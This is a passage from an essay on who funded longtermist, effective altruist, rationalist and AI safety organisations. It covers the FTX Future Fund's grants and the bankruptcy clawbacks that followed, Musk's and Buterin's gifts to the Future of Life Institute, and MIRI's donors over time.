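EA and longtermist institutions received the most. The staff listed one grant under "Other", for $15 million, the same amount as the fund's grant to Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. Adding it to the EA row gives about $49 million, or 37 percent of the total. The Centre for Effective Altruism received about $14 million for general support. Fortune noted that the fund gave substantial sums to groups close to its board.

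Biosecurity came second with $30 million, a third of which was an investment in HelixNano, a startup developing a COVID-19 vaccine. AI safety received about 15 percent of the money, although the fund made more grants in AI (76) than in any other area. Regrantors chose the recipients of more than half of the AI money, including $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant based on language models.

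The table has no separate rows for forecasting or rationalist projects. The fund put at least $3.2 million into forecasting: a $2 million grant to the Swift Centre, which employs professional forecasters; a $1 million investment in the prediction market Manifold; and a $200,000 grant to the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute for a programming language for estimates. The clearest rationalist grant was $2 million to Lightcone, though FTX's grants to Lightcone eventually reached about $4 million.

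Life extension and human enhancement were not among the fund's areas of interest. The June update lists about 30 grants with their amounts, covering nearly half of the money, and none was for either cause. The area called "Empowering exceptional people" involved finding and supporting talented people, for example through scholarships for high school students. The closest thing to a transhumanist project was a plan that never became a published grant. In a July 2023 complaint, lawyers for FTX's bankruptcy estate quoted a memo between Bankman-Fried's brother Gabriel and an officer of the FTX Foundation about buying the island nation of Nauru. The memo described a shelter where effective altruists could survive a catastrophe and a laboratory for human genetic enhancement.

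At least $11 million of the $132 million went to investments rather than gifts. FTX's much larger stake in Anthropic was separate from the fund.

### Whether one ideology explains the grants

The team gave longtermist reasons for causes that look unrelated to one another. A commenter on *Announcing the Future Fund* was surprised to see economic growth on the list, since effective altruists usually prefer to work on specific risks. The team replied that growth was good from a longtermist point of view, though it was more confident about neglected existential risks such as AI and engineered diseases. Another commenter asked why the fund's mission mentioned only humanity. The team said that it cared about animals too, but that influencing humanity's path was the main way it could help both. After the open call, the team considered asking applicants how their work would make humanity more likely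 to survive or flourish "thousands of years from now".

This is stronger evidence of a single guiding view than anything Thiel, Tallinn or Moskovitz has offered, but it is evidence about the fund rather than its donor. A fund set up to serve longtermism would look uniform even if its donor had many other interests. The FTX Foundation also ran FTX Climate, described on the Effective Altruism Forum as an initiative to make the exchange carbon-neutral and fund work on climate change. FTX money also went to political groups. The estate later sued six of them to recover $28.75 million, most of which had gone to Republican-aligned groups, according to Law360.

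The estate's lawyers sued to recover $71 million, most of it invested in life-science companies, and alleged that the philanthropic spending was meant to win Bankman-Fried political influence and goodwill, according to Digital Money Box's *FTX Foundation under Scrutiny as Bankruptcy Team Pursues $71M Recovery*. The allegation helped their case, so it is weak evidence on its own, and a donor can want both to do good and to be admired for it. It also matters less for the Future Fund because Beckstead's team decided how to use the fund's money, though Bankman-Fried's motives may explain why the fund had it.

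The Future Fund is the clearest case of one ideology motivating many gifts, if that ideology is longtermism. It supports Gebru and Torres's claim that longtermism, effective altruism and AI safety drew on the same money for the same reasons, but it offers little support for extending the claim to the transhumanist ideologies they group with these.

### Recipients who were not longtermists

Recipients could take the Future Fund's money simply because it paid for work they wanted to do, without sharing the fund's beliefs. The fund pledged $7.5 million to Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on poverty, disease and other global problems. It gave $1 million to the Federation of American Scientists for work on skilled immigration and AI policy. It also gave $150,000 to Moncef Slaoui, who had directed the American government's COVID-19 vaccine program, to write a memoir.

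Universities could also be interested in the fund's grants without holding a view about the distant future. In the comments on the launch announcement, their administrators asked for the foundation's postal address and its policy on overhead costs. One at the University of California, Irvine, could not confirm that the foundation was a registered charity, which affected how much overhead the university had to charge. Beckstead and colleagues complained that many applicants seemed to have "shoehorned" their projects into the fund's areas of interest, as people tend to do when a new donor offers $100 million.

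Grants can also change what people work on. The fund gave Lionel Levine, a Cornell mathematician, $1.5 million for him, his students and his collaborators to work on AI alignment. One regrantor read a paper on biological weapons by Braden Leach, a law student, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down a law firm. Such grants may spread the funder's beliefs, even to recipients who did not hold them at the start.

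### The collapse and the claims for repayment

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, and the Future Fund's team announced its resignation the same day. In a letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and three colleagues apologized to grantees and offered to answer questions in their personal capacities. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. According to a Reuters report summarized by the American Bankruptcy Institute, some university researchers never received money the fund had promised them, while others tried to return grants before a court could order them to.

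Grantees who had been paid risked having to return the money. American law lets a bankruptcy estate reclaim certain payments that a company made before it failed, so that its creditors can share the money. A charity may have to repay a gift even if it knew nothing about the fraud and has already spent the money on the promised work, because it gave the company nothing of similar value in return.

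In *FTX Examiner Report*, Molly quotes a court-appointed examiner on how the FTX estate tried to recover charitable donations. The estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 donations from across the FTX group and pursued the largest first. They had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. They decided that the smallest donations were not worth the cost of recovering, but Molly knew of many recipients of less than $50,000 who had received letters demanding repayment.

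Effective Ventures, which then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and other EA projects, made the largest known repayment in these movements. Its American charity agreed to repay $22.5 million, according to Cameron's *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (2023). Its British charity paid another $4.3 million, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate* (2024). The total, $26,786,503, was everything the two charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to *EV updates* (2023). A law firm hired by Effective Ventures found no evidence that the charities' staff or trustees had known about the fraud. The Charity Commission for England and Wales later concluded that the British trustees had acted diligently and quickly after the collapse.

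Lightcone's dispute took longer. The estate rejected its settlement offer and sued Lightcone and the Center for Applied Rationality in May 2024, as the docket on PacerMonitor shows. Lever (2024) reported in *FTX Wants Calif. Org To Return $5M In Donations* that the estate wanted about $5 million. Lightcone counted only about $4 million of this as grants, nearly all of which it had spent before FTX failed. The other $1 million was an escrow deposit that FTX had paid on its behalf. Habryka wrote in *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024) that Lightcone returned about half of what it had received and spent another 15 percent on legal fees.

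Both disputes are now over. The estate settled another donations suit for $16 million in January 2024 (Wittenberg, 2024, *FTX Strikes $16M Deal To End Donations Clawback Suit*) and dropped its six suits against political groups in July 2025. FTX's recovery trust was still closing cases against businesses in December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *FTX Trust Ends $50 Million Suit Against African Fintech Firm*). New claims against ordinary grantees are unlikely in 2026, because an estate generally has only two years from the bankruptcy filing to bring them unless the recipient agreed to an extension.

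### Who depended on the fund, and who replaced it

Lightcone's budget fell from $8 million a year to $3 million as its funding dried up in 2023. Spread evenly over a year, FTX's grants of about $4 million would have covered at most half of the earlier budget, so their loss cannot explain the whole drop. But Lightcone had also planned around money it expected to receive. Habryka says FTX encouraged it to expand aggressively. Lightcone bought and renovated a hotel in Berkeley, now the Lighthaven campus, for more than $22 million, without FTX grants for the project. Encouragement from a donor can also make an organization dependent, but it does not appear in grant records.

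The Future Fund had awarded $3.9 million to the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants to individuals, though it is unclear how much of this the Future Fund paid. The award equaled almost a third of the $12.16 million that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out between January 2022 and April 2023, according to *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Losing such a grant also affects people who never applied to FTX and may not have known where their funding came from.

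Effective Ventures had to repay far more than Lightcone, but its projects seem to have lost less. It paid with money that had come from FTX or that the original donors had agreed could go toward the settlement. Habryka guessed in *Habryka's Quick takes* that Open Philanthropy was covering the American charity's share. The Centre for Effective Altruism replied that the money was already secured and that no project would have to contribute more, but it did not name the donor. If Habryka was right, Moskovitz and Tuna's money replaced Bankman-Fried's at the center of the movement. Effective Ventures decided soon afterwards to split its projects into independent organizations, partly because FTX's collapse had exposed the risks of keeping them in one legal entity.

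Tallinn did much the same for Lightcone, though on stricter terms. He and SFC, an organization associated with his fund, provided $1.7 million toward Lightcone's settlement, partly as an advance on future gifts. Tallinn would then pay only half of each grant SFF recommended to Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million. The arrangement was still in force in late 2025, when SFF matched donations to Lightcone at 12.5 percent instead of 25 percent.

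Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb each gave Lightcone $1 million in 2023, and the blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000. Most of the rescue money thus came from people who already funded these movements, two of whom made their fortunes in cryptocurrency, like Bankman-Fried. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom that had also received a grant from Bankman-Fried's philanthropy, told its staff it would use other resources to continue the work. Lightcone had fewer alternatives, and Habryka estimated, very roughly, that by late 2024 it could count on only a sixth of its 2022 funding sources, because FTX had collapsed, Good Ventures had withdrawn, and half of Tallinn's future grants would go toward the advance.

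## Elon Musk, Vitalik Buterin and the Future of Life Institute

Vitalik Buterin gave Lightcone $1 million in 2023. Two years earlier, he had given the Future of Life Institute (FLI) cryptocurrency that FLI valued at about $666 million. Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and three others founded FLI in 2014, and Elon Musk became its first major donor the next year, when he pledged $10 million. Buterin's and Musk's gifts are the two largest that FLI is known to have received from individuals. Musk has since started an AI company, from which FLI refuses to take money, and Buterin has publicly criticized FLI's campaigns.

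### Musk's $10 million

In January 2015 FLI held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico, which Tallinn alone paid for, according to its *2015 Annual Report* (2016). FLI also published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it, as did the founders of DeepMind. Musk gave the signatures as his reason for donating. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the announcement, published in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), adding that he agreed with them. Longtermist writing had probably influenced him, since he had recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the year before, but many computer scientists outside these movements shared the concern he cited.

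The money paid for a grant competition. About 300 researchers asked for a total of $105 million, and FLI announced 37 winners on July 1, 2015. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, and Daniel Dewey, who later ran its AI program, helped FLI administer the competition. Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy (Moskovitz and Tuna's grantmaker) were therefore all involved in FLI's first year of work, as one would expect in a field with very few donors.

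FLI has published several totals for the first round. In *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, Kumar (2015) gives about $7 million and says that FLI kept the program's remaining $4 million for later. The annual report gives $7.1 million, though the 37 grants in it add up to $6.7 million. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million.

| Recipient | Number of grants | Total |
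|---|---|---|
| University of Oxford | 3 | $1,852,000 |
| Stanford University | 5 | $770,000 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | 2 | $400,000 |
| University of California, Berkeley | 2 | $393,000 |
| MIRI | 2 | $299,000 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | 1 | $120,000 |
| Center for Applied Rationality | 1 | $112,000 |
| All others | 21 | $2,759,000 |

The largest grant by far, $1.5 million, was for a research center under Bostrom. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes it as a joint grant to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn had co-founded. The other Oxford grants went to Owain Evans, for work on how AI systems could infer human values, and Michael Wooldridge, for a code of ethics for AI research. MIRI received $250,000 for research on aligning superintelligent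 systems with human interests and $49,310 for AI Impacts, a project on when advanced AI might arrive. Stuart Russell at Berkeley won the largest grant for a single research project, $342,727.

Bostrom's center, MIRI, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Center for Applied Rationality together received about $2 million, or 30 percent of the total. Most of the rest went to university researchers, including Manuela Veloso, who wanted AI systems to explain their decisions, and Michael Wellman, who studied AI's threats to the financial system. Sixteen reviewers assessed the applications, so MIRI's grant is poor evidence of what Musk thought of it.

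Musk's gift is also hard to find in FLI's tax returns. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* shows that FLI reported only $2.1 million in contributions from all donors in 2015, and $10.4 million over the four years to 2018. In its annual report, FLI thanks the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for managing the donor-advised fund that funded its grants. Much of Musk's money probably went to the researchers through that fund, bypassing FLI's accounts.

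### The rest of Musk's giving

According to Inside Philanthropy's *Musk Foundation*, Musk's foundation says it supports five areas: the development of safe AI, renewable energy, human space exploration, pediatric research, and science and engineering education. Life extension is not among them. Fortune (2022) reports that the foundation gave FLI a further $4 million. If FLI received this in 2021, it made up most of the $4.6 million in cash FLI raised that year.

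Musk's foundation gave the X Prize Foundation $117.45 million between 2021 and 2024, according to tax filings in Grantable's *X Prize Foundation Inc*. That is more than eight times what he is known to have given FLI. Most of the money probably went to the $100 million prize for capturing carbon dioxide that Musk announced in January 2021, which has little to do with transhumanism. The X Prize Foundation would still show up as a shared recipient in a comparison of Musk's and Thiel's grants, because Thiel included it in his 2010 evening for "breakthrough" charities.

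Some of the foundation's other gifts went to recipients with ties to Musk or his businesses. Fortune (2024) lists gifts to a Texas county where debris from a SpaceX rocket had fallen and to a small school where five of the dozen or so pupils were his children. The foundation also gave $100 million to a charity run by the head of his family office. It gave away $160 million in 2022, forty times the later gift to FLI. In 2024, recipients in Texas got 82 percent of its grant money, according to Grantable.

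Fortune found few obvious signs that effective altruism had affected Musk's giving, although his foundation had an adviser who was active in the movement, the former professional poker player Igor Kurganov. Several recipients told Fortune that Kurganov was their main contact there. Critics who see Musk as a longtermist donor usually cite his August 2022 recommendation of *What We Owe the Future*, Will MacAskill's book-length case for longtermism, which Musk called "a close match for my philosophy". He may well have meant it, but his foundation's grants don't look like those of the FTX Future Fund, which MacAskill was then helping to run.

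Musk has pursued his ideas about humanity's future mainly through companies. He invested early in DeepMind and helped found and fund OpenAI, and SpaceX exists partly to settle Mars. This could support the view that he shares much of the TESCREAL outlook, but it also makes his philanthropy poor evidence of whether he does.

### Musk's company and the pause letter

In March 2023, FLI published an open letter calling for a pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Musk signed it, and had registered a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada earlier that month. When he announced the company publicly in July, he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so he would try to build it well himself.

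This position is coherent, because a person can want everyone to stop and still prefer to compete if nobody else does. But a pause at the level of GPT-4 would also have given a new competitor time to catch up, so Musk's signature is weaker evidence of his beliefs than it would be if he had nothing to gain. His 2015 gift is better evidence, because he made it before he had his own AI company.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) accepts no donations from companies that seek to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). FLI's *Finances* lists Anthropic and "Elon Musk's SpaceXAI" as examples. The rule applies to companies, so it would not necessarily exclude a personal gift from Musk. FLI still credits Musk with its seed funding, which he provided before he built the company.

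### How a joke currency became an endowment

Buterin's gift originated in a publicity stunt by the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency. In 2021 they sent him more than half of all its coins without asking, so that they could tell buyers that the co-creator of Ethereum owned a large share. The price then rose so fast that his holding reached a book value of over $1 billion.

Buterin expected the bubble to burst and rushed to sell. He recalled in March 2026 that he needed two 78-digit numbers to access the coins, one on a piece of paper in his backpack and the other in a closet in Canada. He phoned his stepmother, who read him the second number so he could add it to the first. *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (Malwa, 2026) reports that Buterin sold what he could for ether and gave $50 million to GiveWell.

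Buterin still had a huge number of Shiba coins. According to Fortune (2021), he destroyed most of them by sending them to a "burn wallet", an address from which nobody can retrieve them. He split the rest between CryptoRelief, a fund for India's COVID-19 crisis, and FLI. FLI had shown him a plan that covered the major existential risks and work to promote peace and better public reasoning.

According to Intellispect, FLI's 2021 tax return lists noncash contributions of $665,882,523. The public figures do not identify the donor, but FLI calls Buterin its largest donor "by far", so nearly all of this must be his gift. The figure is roughly the number of coins multiplied by their market price when FLI received them, not the amount FLI got for them.

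The two amounts can differ a lot when few people want to buy. Suppose a charity receives 400 coins that last sold for $1 each, so it records a gift of $400. Four buyers will each take 100 coins, at prices of $1, 80 cents, 60 cents and 40 cents. The charity sells all the coins for $280, and its accounts show a $400 gift and a $120 loss, although nobody offered it $400. The price can also fall for unrelated reasons while the charity is selling, as prices across the cryptocurrency market did in May 2021.

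FLI's returns give a rough range for what it received.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Noncash gifts, as recorded in 2021 | $665.9 million |
| Loss on asset sales in 2021 | −$123.6 million |
| Proceeds if FLI lost nothing more on the coins | $542.3 million |
| Loss on asset sales in 2022 | −$90.0 million |
| Proceeds if the 2022 loss was also entirely on the coins | $452.3 million |

FLI had $2.4 million in assets before the gift, so the 2021 loss must have come almost entirely from the coins or from things it bought with the proceeds. The 2022 loss is harder to attribute, because by then FLI also held about $335 million in other securities. The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* put its total investment loss for 2022 at $150.8 million, but this includes unrealized losses on investments it still held. Buterin says FLI raised roughly $500 million, which is near the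 middle of the range.

Buterin said he had expected FLI to get only $10 million to $25 million from the thinly traded currency, less than 4 percent of the value FLI recorded.

*Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021) gives the Indian half of the gift a headline value of $1.2 billion, nearly twice FLI's figure, though Buterin described the two gifts as halves. The $1.2 billion included other joke currencies, and a different valuation date could explain much of the remaining difference. The two headline figures are therefore a poor guide to which cause he cared about more.

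### What FLI did with it

FLI raised $481,825 in 2020. The gift it recorded from Buterin in 2021 was almost 1,400 times that amount. In 2022, its contributions from all donors totaled $21,898.

FLI gave much of the money to other organizations. In 2021 it made three grants to organizations: $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for work supporting FLI's mission, $3.25 million to the Improve the News Foundation for "truth-finding tools", and $120,000 to The Future Society for advocacy on the European Union's AI Act. In 2022 it gave other charities $372.7 million. It has also given $25,025,000 to establish and fund the Future of Life Foundation, a related organization, according to Kindora.

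A much larger grant, of $162.6 million, established the Lightcone Foundation, which Kindora also classes as related to FLI. The foundation is separate from Lightcone Infrastructure, the rationalist group. If FLI made this grant by the end of 2025, it must have done so in 2022, because it spent less than $50 million in every other year. The grant would then have been about 44 percent of FLI's grants that year.

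Some of this money seems to be returning to FLI. *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), from the German parliament's lobbying register, shows that the Lightcone Foundation gave FLI about €38.5 million in 2025 for unrestricted use, nearly all the donations FLI received that year. FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025 and says its "funds functioning as an endowment" covered the gap between income and spending. Adding Buterin's gift to FLI, FLI's grant to the foundation and the foundation's gift to FLI would count some of the same money three times.

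The year before, FLI reported $21.1 million in contributions on its tax return. An earlier version of FLI's *Finances* put its 2024 income from "individual and new donors" at only $85,000 and said the endowment had covered the shortfall, so most of the $21.1 million probably came from related foundations too. Anyone who read only the tax return could easily conclude that FLI had found new supporters.

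### Buterin's other gifts

Buterin has given to all four movements. In 2018 he donated $2.4 million in ether to the SENS Research Foundation, which Thiel had also supported. In May 2021 he gave the Methuselah Foundation 1,000 ether, then worth about $4 million, and a large amount of Dogelon Mars, a joke currency. He also gave to MIRI that month. In 2023 he organized Zuzalu, a two-month gathering in Montenegro of about 200 people interested in cryptocurrency, longevity, AI and other subjects.

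Buterin has supported life extension for longer and more consistently than Tallinn or Moskovitz. He was a Thiel Fellow, but the fellowship accepted people with all kinds of projects, so this is weak evidence that he got the interest from Thiel.

Buterin's giving on pandemics is at least as prominent. CryptoRelief also sold its coins for far more than he had expected. It spent part of the money on medical infrastructure in India and passed part to Balvi, Buterin's initiative for COVID-19 and pandemic research. In early 2022 Buterin said CryptoRelief was returning $100 million for this research. The $50 million for GiveWell and the gift to CryptoRelief have no particular connection to transhumanism or AI, and together they may well exceed the money FLI raised. Buterin also gave 500 ether to the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules. That cause belongs to none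 of the four movements, though it resembles seasteading, which interests Thiel.

### Defensive acceleration

In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Buterin explained what connects several of these interests. He argued that technology has brought enormous benefits and that delaying it does great harm, but that people should choose which technologies to speed up. He called his position "d/acc", adapting "e/acc" (effective accelerationism), whose supporters want AI and other technology to advance as fast as possible. The "d" can stand for "defense, decentralization, democracy and differential".

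Buterin's argument depends on the difference between technologies that make attacks easier and those that make defense easier. Clean indoor air protects people from many airborne diseases, including ones designed with AI, even if nobody has identified the attacker. A rule that AI models must refuse to help design diseases works only if every capable model follows it. Buterin therefore wants to fund air filtration, early detection of pandemics and secure computer hardware, and to publish the designs so that no government or company controls them. In or shortly before March 2026, he allocated about $40 million to such goals, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's AI Strategy* (2026).

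Defensive technology offers less protection against the danger that worries MIRI. Air filters and secure chips would help against a terrorist, but perhaps not against a superintelligent AI that could find other ways to do harm. Buterin is not opposed in principle to a pause in response to this danger. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested making AI's users, developers or owners liable for damage and, if that wasn't enough, building the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

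In his 2023 essay, Buterin also connected AI safety with human enhancement, suggesting that closer links between brains and computers might let people keep real control in a world with superintelligent AI. The organizers of SFF's enhancement round later made a similar argument. Gebru and Torres could reasonably cite this as evidence that the same vision of the future motivates his gifts to both AI safety and transhumanist groups. That vision explains less about his gifts for malaria prevention or Indian hospitals, which he could justify without any view about superintelligence.

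### Buterin's criticism of FLI

On March 13, 2026, Buterin wrote publicly that FLI had changed direction since his gift. He said it had made "cultural and political action" its main method, unlike the approach it had shown him in 2021. By his account, FLI justifies this by saying that AI is advancing quickly and somebody must counter the lobbying budgets of large AI companies. He said he had raised his concerns with FLI several times. FLI did not immediately reply to a request for comment from CoinDesk, the cryptocurrency news outlet that published Malwa's article.

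Buterin's general objection was that "large-scale coordinated political action with big money pools" can easily have unintended results, including a backlash and solutions that are authoritarian or fragile. He gave the example of biosafety, where FLI has mainly tried to build safeguards into AI models and machines that make biological material, so that they refuse dangerous requests. He called this "very fragile", because people can trick a model into ignoring its safeguards or remove them with further training. He feared that supporters of this approach would next want to ban open-source AI, and then to help one supposedly good company dominate the world. He also pointed out that governments usually exempt their own security agencies from such rules, although those agencies can be a source of the danger.

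The point about fragile safeguards is strong, particularly for models that anyone can download and modify. The prediction about a single dominant company is less convincing as a criticism of FLI, which has called for all companies to hold back and takes no money from any of them. Buterin worries about central control, much as Thiel does, but still supports work on AI risk. He praised FLI's research on preventing AI from concentrating power, and a "pro-human" declaration that he said united conservatives, progressives and libertarians.

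FLI's turn to politics was also less abrupt than his account suggests. Its 2015 letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and by 2021 one of its four employees was a director of American and international policy. That year it also paid for The Future Society's advocacy on the AI Act. The biggest change was in scale. FLI now has more than 35 full-time staff, and its spending on media and outreach rose from about $1.9 million in 2024 to $5.8 million in 2025. Grants to other charities were still its largest expense in 2025, at $26.7 million, although *Vitalik's $1B SHIB Accident* (Noda, 2026) calls Buterin's gift an "AI lobbying war chest".

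### A recipient that no longer needs its donor

Buterin's disagreement had little financial effect on FLI because his gift was unconditional and he had no further payments to withhold. At FLI's 2025 rate of spending, $500 million would last nearly eleven years, even without investment returns. Lightcone, by contrast, had to cut its budget after FTX collapsed. Apparently without intending to, Buterin gave FLI the kind of security that Habryka had wanted Moskovitz to give an independent grantmaker.

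A gift like this can show what the donor wanted when he made it, but the recipient's later actions are poor evidence of his aims. Buterin chose FLI after seeing a broad plan and says he expected it to raise at most $25 million. He said this almost five years later, when he had a reason to distance himself from FLI, so his recollection may be self-serving. Still, few people in 2021 would have expected anyone to sell so many Shiba coins for close to their listed price. DAIR's label therefore greatly overstates what he thought he was giving up, because it implies that the gift was a $665 million commitment to the TESCREAL movements.

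The size of a gift is also a poor guide to who controls the recipient. FLI says that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions. Tallinn has given far less, but he is one of FLI's five directors, and the earlier version of its finances page named him as the only donor who influenced its positions. FLI's campaigns since 2021 are therefore better evidence of Tallinn's aims than of Buterin's, although Tallinn has only one vote in five.

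## Who has paid for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Thiel, Tallinn and Buterin have all given money to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Moskovitz and Tuna supported it for years through Open Philanthropy, and some of Musk's $10 million reached it through FLI's grant competition. Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, gave $132,226. These donors disagree about AI, and MIRI has changed its aims several times since 2000, so its funding history is a good test of how closely a donor and a recipient have to agree.

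### Changing aims and changing donors

| Period | Main known funder | What MIRI was mainly trying to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | No single large donor known | Build a friendly AI |
| 2006–2015 | Peter Thiel | Build one safely, then work out the theory first |
| 2016–2020 | Open Philanthropy | Research how to align advanced AI |
| 2021–2025 | An anonymous investor and Vitalik Buterin | Alignment research until about 2022, then public warnings |
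| 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | Persuade governments to halt the race to superintelligence |

Yudkowsky founded the organization with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. Until 2006, its tax returns listed its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It spent about two years on a programming language for building that AI and cancelled the project in 2003. In 2004 and 2005 it sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's annual conference. MIRI was probably closest to organized transhumanism in those years, before its famous donors arrived. Thiel's first matching offer, for $100,000, opened in December 2005.

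In 2013 the organization took its present name, cut back its public outreach and turned to mathematical research. Its new mission was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", though the statement still allowed MIRI to build such an AI itself "as necessary". Thiel continued to support MIRI after this change, making his last known pledge almost two years later. By then it had other large donors. Tallinn and the businessman Edwin Evans had matched up to $125,000 in donations in the winter of 2010–11, and McCaleb gave $500,000 worth of the cryptocurrency XRP in early 2014.

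Open Philanthropy first funded MIRI in 2016, with a grant of $500,000. By 2020 it was giving $4.38 million a year, which MIRI (2020) put at roughly 60 percent of its predicted budget. Income from MIRI's fundraisers fell from $2.5 million in 2017 to about $600,000 in 2019. MIRI thought two of the reasons were lower cryptocurrency prices and its decision in November 2018 to keep most new research private, which made its work harder for donors to judge.

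Two gifts then made fundraisers unnecessary for several years. In May 2021 MIRI announced $15.6 million in the cryptocurrency MKR from an anonymous donor and 1,050 ether, worth $4.4 million, from Buterin. Together the gifts could cover about three years of MIRI's spending, which ranged from $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024.

Around 2022, MIRI stopped treating technical research as its main work, having already admitted slow progress on the research it began in 2017. It announced a new strategy in 2024, when it still had just over two years of reserves, according to MIRI (2024). One team now warns the public about superintelligence, and another drafts policies for halting its development. MIRI held no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025, so it could make this change without first asking donors to pay for it. Buterin's money probably helped fund the change, much as it paid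 for FLI's political campaigns.

When MIRI asked for money again, it was unsure how many of its past funders would support the new work (MIRI 2025). About 350 people gave $1.8 million, 62 percent of it from 155 returning donors. SFF matched $1.6 million. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the $6 million goal, and soon afterwards Moskovitz gave $10 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). MIRI had expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, so Moskovitz's gift alone would cover more than a year.

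### MIRI's list of contributors

MIRI lists donors who have given at least $5,000 and want public credit. The table shows the largest totals from the April 30, 2026 version of that list, with the gifts identified in other records.

| Contributor | Total | Known gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $15,925,143 | $14.6 million in four general-support grants, 2016–2020 |
| Vitalik Buterin | $5,411,216 | $763,970 in 2017 and $4,378,159 in 2021 |
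| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $3,372,000 | Probably includes the $1.6 million match from 2025 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1,631,447 | Shared the 2010–11 match with Evans |
| Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 | Matching campaigns and an outright pledge |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $1,101,000 | $600,000 in 2019 and $300,000 in 2020 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $788,994 | $50,000 in 2019 and $100,000 in 2020 |
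| Jed McCaleb | $773,137 | $500,000 in 2014 |
| Loren Merritt | $750,000 | Dates not published |
| Edwin Evans | $639,196 | Shared the 2010–11 match with Tallinn |

The list omits MIRI's anonymous donors and Moskovitz's $10 million. The four earlier grants account for most of Open Philanthropy's total, so the $10 million cannot be part of it. Smaller Open Philanthropy grants make up some of the remainder, including $150,000 to help programmers retrain for work on AI safety.

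### One person in several rows

The rows for SFF, Tallinn and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative add up to $6,104,447. Much of this came from Tallinn, who provides most of the money SFF distributes and funded the Berkeley group's grantmaking. He is fourth on the list, but if all of the money was his, he gave more than Buterin. Some of SFF's recommendations drew on other donors, however. In May 2020, for example, SFF announced $280,000 for MIRI from Tallinn, $40,000 from McCaleb and $20,000 from its own account, which Tallinn had funded indirectly.

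Adding the three rows does not count any dollar twice if MIRI entered each payment in only one row. Double counting occurs when someone adds Tallinn's own records to MIRI's list, because the total then includes both his payment to the Berkeley group and the group's payment to MIRI.

Matching can also inflate the total, because MIRI's figures for donors include matching funds. MIRI does not explain how it counted SFF's match in the 2025 campaign, but if it credited the match to both SFF and the donors, the list would overstate MIRI's income by $1.6 million.

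MIRI is also a fiscal sponsor, so some of the money it has received was for other projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round lists MIRI as the receiving charity for $851,000, all of it for AI Impacts and the Eisenstat Research Program. MIRI itself has no grant in that round. FLI's total on MIRI's list is $412,252, which is $252 more than the sum of a $250,000 research grant from the 2015 competition and the $162,000 that FLI gave AI Impacts in 2023. The near match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that MIRI includes money for sponsored projects in its totals.

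Tallinn should also not be credited with the grants of every possible intermediary. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in *July 2021* that he gave the Long-Term Future Fund $675,000 through SFF. But the fund made its known grants to MIRI in 2019 and 2020, so they cannot have come from that gift.

### The anonymous investors

MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* ranks an anonymous Ethereum investor, who gave in 2018 and 2021, first among contributors and Open Philanthropy second. If the ranking is by amount, the investor gave more than $15.9 million in total, including $15.6 million in 2021.

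Another anonymous Ethereum investor, who gave in 2026, ranks fourth, between Buterin and Tallinn. This is probably the donor of the $2.9 million gift from January, since that amount would fit there. A third gave $1.01 million in 2017, which MIRI (2017) announced as its largest donation up to then. Together, the three investors appear to have given nearly $20 million.

The ranking does not include Moskovitz's 2026 gift. Adding it to Open Philanthropy's grants would probably make him and Tuna MIRI's largest funders, with roughly $24 million. This figure excludes about $1.5 million of the 2020 grant, which Open Philanthropy had planned to raise from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy abandoned the partnership, and other funders paid instead. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* records the foundation's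 own share of the grant as $6,243,750.

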